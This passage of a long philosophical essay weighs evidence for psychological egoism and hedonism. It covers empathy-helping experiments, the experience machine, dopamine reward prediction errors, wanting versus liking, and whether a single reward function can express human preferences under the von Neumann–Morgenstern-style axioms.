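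Batson's group identified several problems with the methods and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy again increased helping. But even if Cialdini's results had held up, they would not have supported egoism on their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism points out, a person who saves for her own old age is being self-interested because she and the old woman are the same person, not because they are alike. To show that helping Elaine is self-interested in that sense, one would have to show that students think they *are* Elaine. Their choosing two overlapping circles does not show that they do. May adds that if people really blurred the boundary between themselves and others, their behaviour would show it, and it doesn't. Students who take Elaine's place know that they will get the shocks instead of her.

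### How well the findings have held up

Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since learned to distrust small experiments. But William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test, with predictions registered in advance and 680 people recruited online, and found clear support for the basic link between empathy and helping.

*Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation* reports a replication of the Janet experiment with 280 undergraduates, which gave more mixed results. Students volunteered no more time when others would know of their decision, which again counts against fear of blame as the motive. But students told to imagine the other person's feelings did not volunteer significantly more time than those told to read objectively, so the original experiment's central effect did not reappear. The instructions may have been too weak, since they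 raised students' reported concern by only about a third of a point. Students who reported more concern did volunteer more time, and this relationship did not clearly differ between private and public decisions.

That last result fits altruism but is weaker evidence for it than the original experiment seemed to provide. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but they couldn't control who felt concern. Students who feel more concern may also have a stronger sense of duty, and duty, rather than concern, could lead them to volunteer.

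A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and others found that telling people to imagine someone's feelings did not significantly increase their concern compared with giving them no instructions, whereas telling them to stay objective reduced it. It appears that the "high empathy" groups in these experiments mostly responded as people ordinarily do, and that the other groups held back because researchers told them to.

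### What an egoist can still say

Stich, Doris and Roedder did not think that Batson's experiments had settled the debate, partly because the experiments mostly removed possible benefits one at a time. Suppose that fear of blame and fear of guilt are each enough to make a student help Janet. The student will still help if the decision is private, because she fears guilt, and she will still help if she has an excuse but decides in public, because she fears blame. Batson believes that no combination of known egoistic motives can explain all the results, but an egoist can still look for one.

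The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism describes an egoistic explanation that nobody has systematically tested: people who feel empathy fear that God will punish them for refusing to help. Using sealed envelopes to keep decisions private would not remove this fear in people who believe that God sees everything. This could explain the behaviour of some believers, but it is a poor explanation for everyone who took part, since many of them presumably did not expect God to punish them for declining a psychologist's invitation to help.

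The entry's other doubts are about altruism, not egoism. A student might help Elaine because she ultimately wants to do what is right, or to follow a norm she grew up with. Batson found no clear evidence for or against ultimate desires to uphold moral principles. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) suggest that people may also help out of habit, repeating what brought rewards in the past even when they expect none. None of these explanations supports egoism, since the student isn't aiming to benefit herself either.

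Batson's experiments therefore count strongly against both theories, even though they don't prove that altruism is true. Relief, guilt, pride and good moods are the pleasures and pains that hedonists usually cite, and people went on helping when they could have gained the pleasures or avoided the pains more easily. The experiments don't show how often people act this way outside a laboratory, and egoism could be false even if they do so only a few times a year.

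### Choosing the less happy option

Economists have studied whether, in more ordinary decisions, people would choose what they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to patients in a doctor's waiting room, university students and a national sample of American adults. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. The researchers asked people which job they would choose, and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

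The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. Agreement ranged from well below half to above 95 per cent, depending on the choice and how the question was asked. When asked about the two jobs, people who gave conflicting answers mostly chose the higher salary while expecting to be happier with more sleep. Carelessness alone would not explain this, since careless mistakes should go in each direction about equally often.

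How people expected the options to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain the gaps. People gave these things weight beyond the effect they expected them to have on their own happiness. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what they chose.

This is harder for hedonists to explain than an ordinary mistake, such as stepping into a scalding shower, where the person misjudges how something will feel. Here people report which option they *believe* would make them happier and then choose the other one. If Nora said she would be happier hiking but went to see her father anyway, a hedonist could not explain her choice as a misjudgement of that kind.

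However, what people say they would choose may differ from what they do. Benjamin and his colleagues therefore looked at real choices in a 2014 study of 561 medical students, who had just submitted the rankings of hospital training posts that would determine where they worked. The students also ranked the same posts by expected well-being, and these rankings implied different trade-offs between features such as prestige than their choices did. Life satisfaction came closer to matching the choices than happiness as a feeling did, even when the researchers added up the feeling over time. If people acted only for their own pleasure, the feeling should have matched better.

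People may answer these questions badly, and what they report as "happier" may not be the pleasure that moves them. But a hedonist who makes this objection can no longer use people's own reports as evidence for hedonism. The 83 per cent agreement is also weaker evidence for hedonism than it seems. People usually expect to be pleased when they get what they want, so the two answers would often agree even if nobody ever chose anything for the sake of pleasure.

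These studies provide almost no evidence against egoism in general. Purpose, control and status plausibly all benefit the person who has them, even when they bring no extra happiness. Only the weight people gave to their family's happiness suggests an interest in anyone else, and the surveys cannot show whether people wanted that happiness for its own sake or for some benefit to themselves, such as a quieter home.

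### The experience machine

Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) separates pleasure as completely as possible from everything else people might want. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Once inside, you would not remember plugging in. Nozick thought that we would refuse to use the machine, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

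Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of the people he asked would not plug in to the experience machine (*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 2014). Among philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent would refuse and 13 per cent would accept.

People might refuse to enter Nozick's machine for reasons other than valuing reality. They may worry that it will break down, find the tank repulsive, or prefer what they already have, which is known as status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested for this bias in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake, and that they could now stay or return to their real lives. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should want to leave this one.

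De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and to choose whether to stay or return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half wanted to leave. The groups were small, but these answers are far from the near-unanimous preference for reality that Nozick's version of the thought experiment seems to show.

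Weijers tried to remove people's attachment to their own lives from the choice. He asked them to choose between reality and an experience machine for a stranger who had, without knowing it, already spent about half of his life in one, so that neither option was more familiar. Respondents split almost evenly. This is a better test of whether people think reality matters to how well a life goes, but a worse test of psychological hedonism, because what people recommend to a stranger may differ from what motivates them when they choose for themselves.

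De Brigard's results weaken Nozick's claim about reality much more than they support hedonism. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because it isn't the one they know is not maximising pleasure. Under hedonism, the students who learned nothing about their real lives had no obvious reason to leave a life they already found agreeable, yet slightly more than half of them chose to leave. A hedonist can say that these students guessed that reality would be more pleasant, or that they did not really believe in the machine.

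Sober and Wilson suggested another hedonistic explanation for refusing the machine. The thought of abandoning one's real life is upsetting, and people may refuse in order to relieve that distress now, even if they would feel wonderful later. This might be true, but it changes the theory, because Bentham's hedonist compares the pleasures and pains that would follow from each option. A person who gives up years of pleasure to avoid a minute's unease is hardly doing that, unless they give that minute extraordinary weight.

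The machine is therefore some evidence against hedonism, though less than one might infer from the figure of 84 per cent. It is hardly any evidence against egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism calls some accounts of self-interest objective, meaning that a person benefits from knowledge or virtue whether or not they enjoy it. Someone who refuses to plug in because they want to write a real novel may still be thinking only of themselves.

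A better test of egoism would be a machine that convinced Nora every Sunday that her father had company, and gave her a lovely afternoon, while he sat alone. If she turned it down because he would be lonely, it would be hard to say what she was protecting for herself. Nozick deliberately excluded such cases from his example by letting everyone else plug in too, so that nobody would have to stay behind to look after others.

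## Whether the brain has one reward signal

Whether Nora's brain learns from one numerical signal is a separate question from what she ultimately wants. One candidate for such a signal is the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that changes how other neurons respond and how strongly they connect to one another.

The midbrain's dopamine neurons send fibres to areas involved in motivation and choice, including the frontal cortex and a deeper structure called the striatum. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes several early signs that these neurons were involved in reward. Cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effects. Rats press bars to stimulate the dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, often in preference to food or sex. Animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food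 when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

### Learning from surprise

The theory of what these neurons do began with Leon Kamin's discovery of an effect called blocking. If food reliably follows a light, a rat comes to expect food when it sees the light. If a sound then accompanies the light, and the same food still follows, the rat learns nothing about the sound. This suggests that animals learn when something surprises them, not simply when two things happen close together. Here the rat already expected the food because of the light.

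In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm, temporal-difference learning, which computes an error at every moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, γ is the discount factor, and V(t) is the learner's current estimate of the value of the state at that time. The reward prediction error, δ(t), is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The learner uses this error to correct its estimate.

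Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice, with a reward of 1, always follows. Let γ be 1, and let each error change the estimate for "light on" by half the error. The estimate for the time before the light stays at 0, since nothing then indicates that juice is coming.

| Trial | Estimated state value of "light on" | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice is due |
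|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| after many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| after many, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is completely unexpected, and the error of 1 raises the estimate to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.5 because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5, and the juice now produces an error of only 0.5. Over many trials, the error moves from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, a negative error occurs at the time it was due.

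Schultz had recorded this pattern from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light appeared and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the time the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

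The theory did not fit every dopamine neuron. Schultz and colleagues found each of these responses in 55 to 80 per cent of them. The neurons also responded to new and striking stimuli, although for most stimuli this response lasted only a few presentations.

Recordings alone couldn't show that the bursts cause learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe how later researchers tested this by making dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so that they could switch them on or off. In a blocking experiment, Steinberg and colleagues used this method to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about a second cue that they would otherwise have ignored. In other experiments, switching the neurons off affected learning in the same way as a disappointing outcome.

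These are strong reasons to think that dopamine can teach an animal. But the experiments don't show whether the signal is a feeling, since a rat might also learn about a cue because the stimulation that came with it felt good. The formula doesn't show this either, because it takes the reward r(t) as given and does not specify what makes juice rewarding.

### Whether the signal is pleasure

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990) that the release of dopamine is pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), she reasoned that a desire must be distinct from the action it explains, or the explanation would be trivial. To find out what desires are, she thought, we should therefore look for whatever in the brain combines with belief to produce action. She held that this is the release of dopamine by the brain's reward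 system, and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

If Morillo is right, pleasure starts everything Nora does. She might still aim at something other than pleasure, since a pleasant thought of her father having company could move her to seek company for him. But Morillo's view would give the hedonist a physical reason to think that pleasure is present whenever anyone acts, which the arguments from ownership and simplicity did not provide.

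The evidence for Morillo's view is that the reward system tends to be active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes can cause pleasure. Many neuroscientists thought the same at the time. Roy Wise had proposed in the 1980s that the brain translates dopamine signals into pleasure, euphoria and "yumminess", and that drugs which block dopamine take away the pleasure of food.

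The prediction error theory already fits poorly with Morillo's view. A trained monkey's dopamine neurons do not respond to juice that arrives as expected. If their bursts were the monkey's pleasure, it would enjoy the light that predicts the juice but not the juice itself. Yet people enjoy many things they fully expect, such as their usual breakfast. A defender of Morillo could reply that we feel slower changes in dopamine levels as pleasure, but those changes are not the error signal.

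The neuroscientist Kent Berridge accepted Wise's theory until his own experiments contradicted it, as he recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018). He needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal works for food, because an animal might stop working even if it still enjoyed the food. Parents have long used such a measure with newborn babies, who lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones, and rats react in much the same way.

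Drugs that disrupt dopamine did not reduce rats' positive reactions to sweetness. Berridge's group then destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' brains. These rats no longer tried to eat, but their faces still showed the normal signs of enjoyment when the researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In the reverse experiment, electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat eagerly without any increase in those signs.

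Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking". He puts both words in quotation marks because he means something narrower than usual. "Wanting" is an urge triggered by a cue or a vivid thought, and it makes the cue attractive and hard to ignore. It usually accompanies the ordinary kind of wanting, in which a person has a goal and beliefs about how to reach it, but one can occur without the other. "Liking" is the brain's immediate positive reaction to a reward, whether or not the person is conscious of it. It depends on a network of small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Stimulating these with opioids and some other chemicals can double or triple the signs of enjoyment, but dopamine never has this effect.

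Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure cautions that most of the evidence comes from invasive experiments on rodents. Studies of people are important because people can say what they feel.

### Drugs, music and people's own reports

Most of the human drug studies that Berridge reviews support his distinction. When researchers suppressed dopamine with drugs or a special diet, people rated the pleasure of food, cocaine or heroin as highly as before, but said they wanted less. Levodopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, did not increase healthy people's ratings of pleasure. When people took amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge closely tracked how much more of the drug they wanted, but not how much they liked it.

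Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found a different result with music. On separate occasions, 27 people listened to music after taking levodopa, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) or a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their enjoyment of the music and their motivation to hear it, measured by how much they would pay for it. Risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also blocks receptors for serotonin, another signalling chemical, so its effect could have more than one explanation, but levodopa's effect is harder to explain without dopamine.

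The music study is evidence against the view that dopamine never affects human pleasure. Dopamine may matter more for music than for sugar because much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what is about to happen, whereas tasting sugar requires no anticipation. But the study doesn't show that dopamine release *is* pleasure. If it were, suppressing dopamine should also have reduced the pleasure of food.

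The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory fits this mixed evidence better. He agrees with Morillo that the reward system is a common cause of action, pleasure and some kinds of thought and attention, but he thinks its activity causes pleasure rather than being pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to prefer his view: some drugs produce pleasure without going through the reward system, rats without a working reward system still enjoy tastes, and some areas that the reward system affects are plausible candidates for the physical basis of pleasure. The evidence for Morillo's view does not count against Schroeder's, because if the reward system normally causes pleasure, it would also tend to be active when people feel pleasure.

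Schroeder thinks the reward system's essential job is a form of unconscious learning. On his account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this reward-based learning. So Nora wants her father to have company if representing him as having company acts as a reward in her brain, strengthening whatever led to it. The desire is about her father, and she can have it without enjoying anything.

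This definition is an attractive way to separate reward from pleasure, but it has strange consequences. A creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires, so long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Three Faces of Desire*, the book in which Schroeder developed the theory, describes the book's major claims as often questionable. One can accept Schroeder's objection to Morillo without accepting his definition of desire.

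### When people want what they do not enjoy

Addiction is the best-known case in which "wanting" and "liking" diverge. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems oversensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it. Seeing a street corner they associate with the drug may then give them an intense urge to take it, even if they enjoy it less than they used to. This oversensitivity can last for years, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have ended.

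Some medicines for Parkinson's disease provided an accidental test by stimulating dopamine receptors directly. At least 15 per cent of patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling, shopping or taking far too much of the medicine. Berridge reports that the patients do not seem to enjoy these activities any more than before, and that the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce or stop the medicine.

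People can also act on a reward without feeling anything. Under some conditions, cocaine addicts will work for an infusion of cocaine and choose it over salt water even when the dose is too low to notice any effect. In another experiment, researchers showed thirsty people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to see consciously. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those shown neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed how people said they felt.

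Psychological hedonism is a claim about the pleasure that people expect, so it can be true even though people pursue things they do not enjoy. An addict may expect more pleasure than the drug delivers, or may take it to be rid of the craving. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, notes that there seems to be no well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something while believing that getting it will bring no pleasure. He thinks that the evidence from Parkinson's patients creates difficulties for hedonism but does not refute it.

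Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, also thinks that Berridge's arguments do not refute hedonism on their own, but that they can with some added philosophical principles. Such principles are needed because Berridge's "wanting" is an urge, and an urge that makes someone reach for a cigarette is not obviously an ultimate desire. Berridge's experiments do refute the inference from "dopamine drives what we do" to "pleasure drives what we do".

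### Whether it is one number

The brain could learn from a single number even if that number is not pleasure. Schultz and colleagues gave an anatomical reason to expect one. Inputs from many parts of the brain converge on the dopamine neurons. In their model, this convergence reduces different kinds of information to a single quantity. The neurons' output spreads widely, so many areas receive the same error signal at once. Recordings seemed to support this, since the neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz (2015) still describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex.

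Since then, researchers have found that dopamine neurons differ according to where their fibres go. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that reward prediction errors are clearest in neurons that project from one part of the midbrain to the lower part of the striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Many other dopamine neurons behave differently, and some appear to signal errors unrelated to reward.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a value-free dopamine signal in mice. The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and got a reward if they then chose the correct port, left or right. In the lower striatum, dopamine rose when a reward came and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, the rear part of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording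 site.

The tail signal is consistent with an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning. When they replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response, so movement alone does not explain the signal. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not change it significantly.

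This signal also affects learning. When Greenstreet and colleagues artificially stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice responded to a sound, the mice became more likely to repeat that response. Stimulating the lower striatum did not produce this bias. They propose that an animal first learns from reward prediction errors which action brings reward, and that action prediction errors then make the action more automatic as the animal repeats it. If people have a similar system, Nora's visits may become easier to repeat partly because she has made so many, regardless of how well they went.

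Rats also produce prediction errors about events without a reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, repeatedly played 14 rats pairs of neutral cues. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens peaked at every cue. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as expected when novelty wears off, but those for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further.

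The researchers then reversed the order of the pairs for five other rats. The responses to B and D returned at once, although the rats already knew these cues well, so novelty cannot explain the return. A prediction error can, because no earlier cue now predicted B and D.

When B later began to signal food, rats with a normally working orbitofrontal cortex (an area at the front of the brain) also looked for food on hearing A more than on hearing C, even though neither A nor C had ever come directly before food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". A single number could indicate that something unexpected had happened, but learning that A leads to B also requires information about which cue was involved.

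One could keep the idea of a single reward signal by treating surprises as rewarding and adding a bonus for them to r(t). Something like this may be true of curious animals. But if we add a bonus for everything that affects dopamine, the claim that the brain learns from reward no longer predicts anything, much as egoism becomes empty if we call every desire self-interested.

### Separate predictions for food, water and salt

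Another group of theories keeps the link to reward but divides it up. Some divide it by the features of a reward or the task that leads to it. In *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), the division is by type of reward, such as food and water. The model learns a separate prediction for each type, with its own prediction error, and combines them only when the animal needs to choose:

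V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each V on the right is the predicted amount of one type of reward, now and in the future, and each m is a weight that depends on how much the animal currently needs that type of reward.

The model explains an experiment that Berridge also describes. Rats learned that one lever signalled sweet liquid and another signalled water three times saltier than the sea, which disgusted them. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and began to nibble and lick it, before tasting the salt again.

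As an invented example of how this could work, suppose the sugar lever predicts 1 unit of sugar and the salt lever 1 unit of salt. With weights of 2 for sugar and −3 for salt, the levers are worth 2 and −3, so the rat avoids the salt lever. If salt deficiency changes the salt weight to 4, the salt lever is immediately worth 4, more than the sugar lever. A rat that had stored only the total of −3 would keep avoiding the salt lever until it tasted salt while deficient and found it better than predicted.

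If an animal's needs never changed, the separate predictions would always add up to the same total as a single prediction. A single reward function can also describe an animal whose needs change, if "short of salt" counts as part of its situation and salt water gets a higher reward there. But that wouldn't explain how the rats knew what to do in a situation that was new to them. Which goals a single number can describe is therefore a separate question from what the brain stores.

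Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that the rats might instead have planned ahead, working out that the lever meant salt and that they now needed salt. They think planning is too demanding to be the whole explanation, because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. In insects, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water and courtship, and there is some evidence that in mammals some dopamine neurons respond more to food and others more to water.

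### A common scale for choosing

An animal that wants both food and water has to decide which to pursue. Economists have long argued that people choose as if they valued different goods on one scale, and there is evidence that the brain does something like this.

Armin Lak and colleagues used monkeys' choices to work out how much each reward was worth to them, then recorded their dopamine neurons while showing them pictures that predicted each reward. The neurons' activity tracked this subjective value. Most of the evidence came from 77 neurons in two monkeys, tested with different juices and levels of risk, but the result also held in one monkey when the rewards were juice and banana. In people, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012) combined 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in one region at the front of the brain reflected how much people valued different types of reward, such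 as food and money.

Millidge and colleagues reanalysed the juice and banana recordings, the only published data they knew of that could test their model in this way. They confirmed that the neurons carried information about overall value, but also found that some responded more to pictures that predicted food and others to pictures that predicted fluid. The recordings cover only 19 neurons from one monkey, so this is weak evidence for separate reward signals. Brain imaging can't settle the question in people, because each point in an image averages over very many neurons and could hide separate groups.

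The two findings are compatible, because an animal may need a common scale when it chooses even if it didn't learn everything from a single signal. For example, someone choosing between two flats has to rank them, but may have kept track of the rent, the noise and the distance from work separately. A common scale also doesn't have to measure pleasure, just as a utility function doesn't.

### Simulated agents with several selves

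Keeping needs separate might also make an animal better at meeting them. Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, tested this with simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables in balance. One kind learned from a single measure that combined all its needs. The other consisted of several smaller agents, each responsible for one need.

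The agents with separate modules did better. They explored their surroundings without anything being added to make them explore, apparently because of how their needs competed. They also coped well when the environment changed, and still kept their variables well balanced as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to this exploration and to the fact that the modules represented what mattered for each need more efficiently. They suggest that similar pressures may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

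A simulation of this kind can show that a design works and which problems it solves. It undermines the assumption that a creature with many needs would learn best by combining them into one reward. But it can't show that human brains use the design, since they may have evolved a different solution. An agent with a combined reward might also do much better with a different learning algorithm. The simulated needs are also much simpler than many human concerns. Eating relieves hunger, but there is no obvious event that would satisfy Nora's concern for her father in the same way.

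## Which goals a single number can express

Even if the brain keeps track of food, water and salt separately, one number might be enough to describe what a person is trying to achieve. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can describe any goal this way, as maximising the expected total of one number.

The hypothesis is true of Nora if some reward function ranks the ways her life could go in the same order as she does. She need not know the function, feel anything when the reward is high, or want reward at all. Sutton took a similar view of goals in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. He asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal, and proposed that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. Psychological hedonism, by contrast, is a claim about what motivates Nora, and it could be false however useful it is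 to describe her as maximising reward.

Sutton's wording is too loose to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues made it exact by working out the conditions someone's preferences must meet for a suitable reward function to exist.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from histories, finite sequences of what an agent observes and does. One history for Nora might be three Sundays of visits followed by a hike. Because she can't be sure which history will happen, her preferences also cover gambles between histories, such as a 90 per cent chance of one and a 10 per cent chance of another. A goal is a ranking of all these gambles. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some point on, she always prefers the gamble it leads to.

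They proved that a reward function matches such a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. They give a procedure for constructing the reward function when all five hold. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The reward in this theorem may depend only on the agent's latest experience, meaning what it has just observed and done. Researchers call this a Markov reward. The utility of a whole history then builds up one step at a time:

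u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is one step of experience, h is everything that follows it, and r(t) is the reward for t. The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary with t, unlike the fixed 0.9 in Nora's table.

The first four axioms are much older. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

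### Careers and flats

Completeness means that, for any two options, a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Most people can compare tea and coffee this way, but careers are harder. Suppose Nora, at twenty, could become a nurse or a cellist and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one career would decide the matter, so an extra £100 a year for nursing should make her prefer nursing. If she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

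*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't just be "greater" than a billiard ball. It has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, a life in nursing may be more useful and a life in music more beautiful, without either being better overall.

Nora may have a preference but not yet know what it is, and £100 may be too little to outweigh her uncertainty. This is plausible if she has never worked in a hospital, but less so if she has tried both careers and knows them well. Her eventual choice of career may not reveal a preference either, since she could pick by tossing a coin. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, partly because completeness is such a strong assumption to make about people.

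*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that completeness fails for living things in general. Evolution produces organisms suited to different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no single scale ranks one above the other. That may be true of evolution, but a grasshopper could still have complete preferences about its own life, so Chang's examples are better evidence about people.

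Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Numbers can't go round in a circle, so no reward function can fit preferences that do. People can end up with circular preferences by following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose Nora compares flats two at a time and takes whichever is better on at least two of three features:

| Flat | Rent | Quiet | Distance from her father |
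|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rent and quiet, B beats C on rent and distance, and C beats A on quiet and distance. If someone pointed out this cycle to Nora, she would probably conclude that her rule was bad. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve such a cycle, and the axiom ruling cycles out is the easiest of the five to accept.

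### A certain million

Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The chocolate is equally likely either way, so it should make no difference.

This sounds obvious, but in 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In the usual version, a lottery draws one of 100 tickets:

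| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them a millionaire for certain. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is much larger. On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. No utilities fit both preferences, since preferring A to B requires 11 × u($1 million) to be more than 10 × u($5 million) + u(nothing), and preferring D to C requires it to be less.

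People who choose A and D may have a good reason. If they took B and drew ticket 1, they would know that they had given up a guaranteed million. We could restore independence by counting "nothing, after turning down a guaranteed million" as a worse outcome than "nothing". That is a fair description of someone who wants to avoid regret. But if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever someone's choices don't fit, independence no longer rules out any choices.

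Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a person's goals from how well the person pursues them, since someone may choose badly. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory relied on a similar axiom, at first gave the popular answers to Allais's choices and then decided he had made a mistake. Other people stand by their answers even after they understand how these conflict with the axiom. If they are right about what they want, no reward function over these outcomes can express it.

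Independence also fails for some goals that include a limit. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose a trip to the woods brings a forager 10 kilos of food on average, with a 2 per cent chance of death, and a trip to the field brings 4 kilos with no risk. The forager accepts a risk of at most 1 per cent, so prefers the field to the woods. But tossing a coin between the two would bring 7 kilos on average at a risk of 1 per cent, which is within the limit, so the forager prefers the coin toss to the field. Mixing each option with an equal chance of the field has therefore reversed the forager's preference. No single reward can make the coin toss the only best policy, because an average of two returns is never higher than the larger of them.

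It would be odd, though, for a person to accept a risk of 1 per cent and absolutely refuse one of 1.01 per cent. Most people probably want to trade food against danger while giving danger a lot of weight, and a single reward can express that.

### Risks that nothing could justify

Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to them as B. For Nora, a life of Sunday visits had a utility of 10 and a life of Sunday hikes −5. If having her cousin do half the visiting has a utility of 4, she should be indifferent between that and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the life of visits and a 40 per cent chance of the life of hikes (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4).

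The axiom fails if some outcome is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary benefit. Parents sometimes say this about risks to a child's life. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call the corresponding assumption "Safety First" in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Suppose A and B are both safe, A is better than B, and C is the terrible outcome. Any gamble between A and C with even the slightest chance of C is worse than B, so no probability of C makes the gamble and B equally good.

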